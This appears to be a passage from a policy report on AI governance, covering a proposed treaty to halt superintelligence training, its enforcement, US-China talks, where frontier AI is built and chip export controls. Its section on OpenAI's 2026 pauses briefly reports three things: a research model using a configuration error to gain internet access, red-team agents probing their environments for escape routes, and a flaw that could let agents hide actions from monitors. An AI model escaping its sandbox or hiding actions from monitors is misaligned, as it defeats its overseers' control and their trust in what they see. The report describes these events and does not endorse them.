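16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 18 days

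10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore complete a training run that required approval in less than three weeks, but would take five years to reach the absolute limit. If better training methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, then after three years the same cluster could match the results of that five-year run in about ten weeks.

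Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The restrictions would cover research towards superintelligence and research that makes cheating easier to hide, but would leave room for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, which makes enforcement more feasible than it sounds.

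A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other countries could eventually act to disrupt its project. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, mentions military force for extreme cases in his own paper. That threat might work against a small state, but neither the United States nor China could safely use it against the other. The main deterrent between those two would be that the other side could resume training.

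Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, the world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but think superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of ten people or fewer. This reply is weaker than it looks because it assumes that those people could control the system, which Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to do.

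The halt might last for decades. Countries could lift it once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and governments had strong safeguards against misuse. If a secret project seemed close to success before then, leaders might have to choose between trusting the treaty and racing to build superintelligence themselves. Keeping the chips makes that choice more dangerous, since a country that left the treaty could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because destroying the chips would also end the safe uses of AI. They admit that their treaty lacks political support and suggest starting with transparency measures.

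### Why enforcement is getting harder

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that governments are losing the means to enforce such a treaty. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in fairly few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But chips are spreading, and smuggled ones leave no proper records. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and armed forces may refuse to show inspectors what they have.

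The total number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's supply. A government that found 99% of the world's chips could still miss enough for a large training run. Legal sales can also spread a lot of computing capacity. Each of the two Gulf companies that may buy 35,000 chips could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit in about eight hours, if every chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second.

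Barnett also expects the politics to get harder. As people come to rely on AI at work and at home, they may resist limits on it, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. A war between the United States and China would make inspections impossible and give both a stronger reason to race.

He thinks governments could reverse some of these changes. A country that refuses inspections today might accept them later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at nuclear sites despite distrusting each other. But nobody can take back a better training method or a copied model. If governments stopped trusting the monitoring equipment on chips, they could still switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but people would then lose the AI they already had.

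Barnett can't say when it will be too late, which makes his argument hard to test, since someone could have given the same warning in 2023 and could give it again in 2030. But his advice doesn't depend much on the date. He wants new chips to report their location, small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and chipmaking equipment to stay out of countries unlikely to cooperate. These steps cost much less than a ban, and a single government can begin most of them. They would also help enforce milder rules on training.

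### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company announced the first pause on 18 August, when it also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement.

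The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days and covered internal use of the most capable models as well as training. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

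The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

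These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly, fix something and carry on, but they are poor evidence about a ban. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, an 11-day pause is roughly 6% of it. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about 23%, a larger loss that still leaves most of the lead. Each company stopped to improve its own safeguards, and no public report shows a competitor stopping in response.

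In September Amodei told a security briefing during the United Nations meetings that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". His call for a slowdown but not a full pause fits the stag hunt quite well. He seems willing to delay his own work by weeks, but wants some assurance that others will slow down too before he delays it longer. A law that applied to every American developer would give him that assurance about OpenAI, but not about China.

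### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Beijing presented the agreement as part of an eight-point consensus that also dealt with tariffs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

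In November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither sharing test methods nor keeping people involved in military decisions limits what a country may train, and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a person had really made a military decision.

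Meanwhile, the two governments still disagree about chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left export controls unresolved, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American limits on AI chips among the threats to better relations. Chip controls slow Chinese developers, which supports the argument that the United States can hold the field back. But they also give China a reason to build its own chip factories and to distrust any American plan for counting chips, and a treaty would need a way to count them.

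Trump has ruled out the kind of agreement that ControlAI and the sponsors of the American bill want. He told the United Nations in September that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". He repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the UN to have the central role, but it might not accept a moratorium, since it also plans to lead the world in AI, and a country that is behind loses little by asking for international rules. An American ban would require Trump to change his mind or Congress to override his veto, and other governments would have reason to doubt that it would last.

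Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can support for now, but that such talks could build confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree which incidents to tell each other about. Congress hasn't passed such a rule. The reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act would let American officials warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent without relying on a company to volunteer the information.

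## Where frontier AI is built, and how much law explains it

A national ban is more likely to move research abroad if other countries have the chips, money and people to take it over, and few do. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, China is a distant second, and countries with strict and lenient laws alike share the small remainder. This fits poorly with the common claim that strict laws drive AI development away, though some laws have delayed products and may have discouraged start-ups. American export controls, which target Chinese developers, have the clearest effect of any legal measure on where companies train their models.

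### Computing power, models and people

Customs and production records show roughly where AI chips end up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. In its *Compute Forecast*, Europe 2031 expects Europe to have about 5% in 2031.

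A cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it, as Pilz and colleagues note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A company in Paris can rent chips in Texas, though the American government could cut off its access.

The largest data centres are American too. Since August 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI found. The current record holder is Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would put Colossus 2 at about 1.16 million. Suppose that each H100-equivalent completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a developer wants to train a model with 10^27 operations:

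Colossus 2: 10^27 ÷ (1.16 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 25 days

Horinger: 10^27 ÷ (8.1 × 10^4 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1 year

Horinger is about as powerful as the world's largest site was in August 2024. It could still train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations in under three weeks, so the gap between it and today's largest sites matters most for the largest training runs.

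China does better on the number of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts models that Epoch AI lists as "notable" for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. In 2025 American organisations produced 50 of them, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. Britain and France produced one each, and no other European country produced any. The list gives a small but influential model the same weight as a frontier one, so it probably overstates the position of countries with less computing power.

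Companies made over 90% of these models, and universities working alone made just one. Research exemptions for universities, such as those in the EU's AI Act, therefore have little to do with who builds frontier AI.

A shortage of researchers doesn't seem to explain Europe's position in frontier AI. Stanford HAI reports that Germany has 58 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants and the United States has 65, while Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands each have more than 75. A data company identifies these people from their published work, so the figures probably miss many at secretive companies. They also leave out China.

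### How far behind are Chinese models?

The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign governments can test them on their own computers. A common way to express the result is to find an American model of about the same ability and count the months between the two releases. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated a lag of about eight months. It then tested a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's testing institute looked only at hacking, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

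| Chinese model | American model of similar ability | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Overall ability | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Long simulated attacks | almost 7 months |

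Evaluators disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI's results for DeepSeek suggested that it was, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which it has stayed roughly constant. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. A single release can change the result, as when GLM-5.2 came out two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro and cut CAISI's estimate of the lag by about two months.

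Rankings change even faster. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It also did better than GLM-5.2 when the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking ability, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the best American models were still far ahead. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might be up to nine months behind.

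Some Chinese developers may be catching up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This works only while somebody else has a better model, so a short lag doesn't mean that Chinese developers could soon take the lead. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies are not neutral, but distillation is a well-known technique.

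### Do strict laws explain the gap?

If strict laws were the main reason for a country's weakness in AI, countries with lenient laws should do better. There's little sign of that in the 2025 figures:

| Country | Main law on frontier AI during 2025 | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal law; California's takes effect in January 2026 | 50 |
| China | Security assessment and filing before public release | 30 |
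| South Korea | Law passed but not yet in force | 5 |
| Britain | None | 1 |
| France | EU AI Act | 1 |
| Canada | None | 1 |

China came second despite having the strictest rules on release, while Britain, which had no statute on frontier AI, did no better than France. Japan's copyright law is among the most generous to developers, yet Epoch AI describes Japan's role in AI computing as marginal, like those of Germany and France. Six countries are far too few for a statistical test, and a strict law could still have kept France from producing a second or third model, but it can hardly have prevented 49 more.

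The American lead also began before the EU laws that might explain it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By then American companies had led for more than a decade. Between 2014 and 2025 Google produced 191 notable models, Meta 86 and OpenAI 59, while the University of Oxford, with 17, was the only European organisation among the top 20. Google's total includes the work of DeepMind, a London company that it bought in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect. Companies may have reacted to the AI Act once the Commission proposed it in April 2021, but that still leaves most of the American lead unexplained.

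China's gap in AI shrank after the government introduced its filing system in August 2023. DW writes that the country went from up to five years behind to a few months behind. The five-year figure is loose, but requiring approval before release didn't stop Chinese companies from catching up.

Money explains more than law about where frontier AI is built. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to *US vs China*, a website that cites Stanford's index. These figures leave out government funding, which matters more in China. American companies also have richer customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Before the current boom, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had large cloud businesses that could pay for data centres and fill them with customers,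 which no European company had.

Electricity is a weaker explanation for the gap between the United States and China, because China generates more than twice as much as the United States. It may matter more in Europe, where companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi also blamed regulation, so he would probably disagree that law is irrelevant.

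Having the chip factories does not do much to attract frontier AI development either. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, but most of them go to American data centres. The American think tank CNAS (2026) says that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand their computing power. When chips are scarce, developers who can pay the most and order years in advance get them first.

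### Moving training and staff

A law can affect AI work without making a whole company leave. A developer might train its models elsewhere, relocate some employees or release a product late, and entrepreneurs might decide not to start a company. A late product launch is weak evidence of where anyone does research, though people often treat all of these effects as evidence that regulation drives AI away.

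Chinese developers are the best-documented case of moving AI training abroad. Unable to buy the best American chips, they began renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. They did so because of an American restriction on hardware rather than a Chinese law on AI. American developers have had much less reason to move their training runs, and the Gulf attracts them mainly with capital and electricity.

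In mid-2025 Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and some staff from China to Singapore and dismissed most of its employees in Beijing. It probably wanted easier access to American investors and AI models. The American government restricts investment in Chinese AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Manus mainly built its product on other companies' models, so its move doesn't show that a frontier laboratory could relocate as easily.

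Researchers don't appear to be leaving Europe in large numbers to escape regulation. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. America's net gain, measured as a 12-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. In 2025, Germany had a net loss of 2.4, France was almost exactly even, and Spain gained 2.6. If the AI Act were pushing researchers towards America, the flow should have grown as the law approached.

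American immigration policy is a likelier cause of the fall than a preference for European rules. In September 2025, for example, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign staff. A researcher who wanted to escape the AI Act might have been unable to get into the United States.

### Threats to leave

Companies sometimes say a law might force them out. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. It has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and signed the EU's Code of Practice. The EU did change its draft after lobbying by several companies, so OpenAI may have stayed partly because it got some of what it wanted.

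Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 but still offers its products in Europe. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them well off, and a company that leaves loses these customers while its competitors keep them.

OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state. Nobody knows whether they would have left, but OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after the milder SB 53 became law. This is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a ban, because publishing the safety framework that SB 53 requires costs a large developer far less than moving thousands of employees. A company that could no longer train its main product would have a much stronger reason to move.

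### Delayed products in Europe

Delayed launches are easier to document:

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

Europeans waited about four months for Bard, five for Apple Intelligence and 18 for Meta AI. None of these delays came from the AI Act, so a government that repealed the Act but kept its privacy and competition laws might still see similar delays. The companies also chose how to respond to those laws. Apple had an interest in making the competition law look harmful, and some observers doubted that the law required it to wait.

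The products reached Europe late, but the companies had trained the models behind them anyway. Meta's case came closest to affecting development. In June 2024, after a request from the Irish privacy regulator, Meta postponed training models on European users' public posts. It continued to train models without those posts and began using them about a year later.

Meta also withheld some research material. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. When it published the weights of Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the multimodal versions excluded people and companies based in the EU. A laboratory in Munich couldn't legally build on weights that one in Zurich could use. Meta's reaction to European law made this research harder, though the law didn't forbid it.

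### Companies that nobody founded

Companies that would have existed under a different law are much harder to count. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman tried to measure part of this effect for the GDPR by comparing venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones in the months that followed, and the average European deal became much smaller.

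Another group of economists (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel) studied apps in Google's online store. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of existing apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps were probably worthless, but the economists concluded that consumers lost useful ones too. Their result depends more on comparing the market before and after the law, because the GDPR applied to developers anywhere in the world who had users in Europe.

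These studies are a good reason to take the cost of regulation seriously, but they can't show what happens to frontier training. A legal bill of €20,000 might stop two people from making an app, but it would hardly matter to a company that spends a billion euros on chips. The investment study also covers only the first months after the change. Some investors may have waited to see how officials would apply the law and returned later.

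In other cases, as with stem-cell scientists who moved to California, access to funding seems to have mattered at least as much as the rules. Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, before the GDPR applied and long before the EU drafted the AI Act. But Mistral started in Paris in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, and raised enough money to train large models, partly because its founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta.

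### American limits on chips for China

Export controls let one country restrict another's research without the other's consent. The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules partly depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with slower connections but about the same processing power. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of them.

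In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the test to performance density, which is roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the department also extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop traders from sending chips to China through third countries. Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20, until the United States tightened controls on it in 2025. With official Nvidia sales on hold, Huawei became the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

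The Trump administration changed direction in December 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is much better than the H20. Lau and colleagues report that the approvals of nearly 880,000 chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Epoch AI has an estimate that implies China had a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If all the approved chips were that powerful, they would have increased the Chinese total by:

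880,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 44%

Some of them were AMD chips, so the real figure could differ. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

Opponents think such sales would give up an American advantage. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. Supporters argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Both sides could be right, since the chips could help developers such as DeepSeek this year and still might hurt Huawei's business over the next five years.

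### Renting chips abroad

Under the controls, a Chinese company couldn't buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent them in a data centre outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on a podcast published as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google's cloud services. He estimated that Malaysia was adding about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

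American officials had warned about renting computing power to Chinese companies without banning it in general. In May 2025 they said that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that American rules still usually allowed Chinese customers to use computing power outside China.

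The interim rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission to start renting them to such a company.

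The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 750 chips manage:

750 × 4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 13 months

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and small models, but would need more than a year to train a model of the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Spreading one training run over several data centres wouldn't help, because the threshold applies to all linked sites together, but running separate experiments at unconnected sites might help.

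The department also anticipated some other ways around the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers intermediaries who train models for Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence whoever the customer is, though US-headquartered companies can avoid this by sending monthly reports. Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

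Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. This sensibly spares ordinary online services, but the same chips can also train a language model, and US officials can't easily tell what a data centre in Malaysia is using them for. The rule also depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary but may not cover a company that has really moved to Singapore. It could therefore encourage Chinese founders to move their companies there, as Manus did.

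Its legal basis is also uncertain. The department claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such renting, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations. The department had even supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. Congress could settle the matter. According to Lau and colleagues, members are trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese users.

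### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. The range is wide because much of the evidence comes from criminal cases and press reports, which cover only smuggling that was detected.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also arise because countries classify and value the same goods differently.

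On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian firms to its list of restricted businesses. Megaspeed had been a major Nvidia customer and faced accusations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he hadn't known about any diversion through the company. If a supplier with Nvidia's resources can lose track of its own chips, inspectors would find it hard to enforce a worldwide training limit.

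### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The controls have made computing power scarcer in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much of it as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much suitable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

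SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and Ahmed cites press reports that Zhipu had to postpone a release because it lost access to chips. Other companies claim success with Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Outsiders have trouble checking either kind of report, and a company that releases a model late has a reason to blame the United States.

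Scarcity also led Chinese companies to turn to openly published models that are good enough for most uses and need fewer advanced chips, according to DW. UK AISI found that its long hacking test cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far in the simulated attack. The controls may therefore have helped spread capable models whose weights no government can take back, a bad result for anyone who hoped the controls would make AI safer.

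It's harder to say how much of the Chinese lag comes from the controls. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much computing power as China since 2022. Suppose a country with that disadvantage can match a given model only once better training methods have cut the computation needed by the same factor. At the slow and fast rates of improvement that Barnett cites, a factor of 3 or 60 a year, it would have to wait:

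Slow rate: log(7.2) ÷ log(3) ≈ 1.8 years

Fast rate: log(7.2) ÷ log(60) ≈ 0.48 years ≈ 6 months

The measured lag of four to eight months is close to the fast rate. If the slow rate is more accurate, Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, such as distillation, renting chips abroad or using a larger share of their computing power for training. The calculation is crude because both countries use many of their chips to run finished models for customers.

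There is also no good comparison group, because no other country has China's researchers and domestic market but free access to American chips. So nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built without the controls. They were already behind before the controls began in October 2022, while they could still buy the same chips as everyone else.
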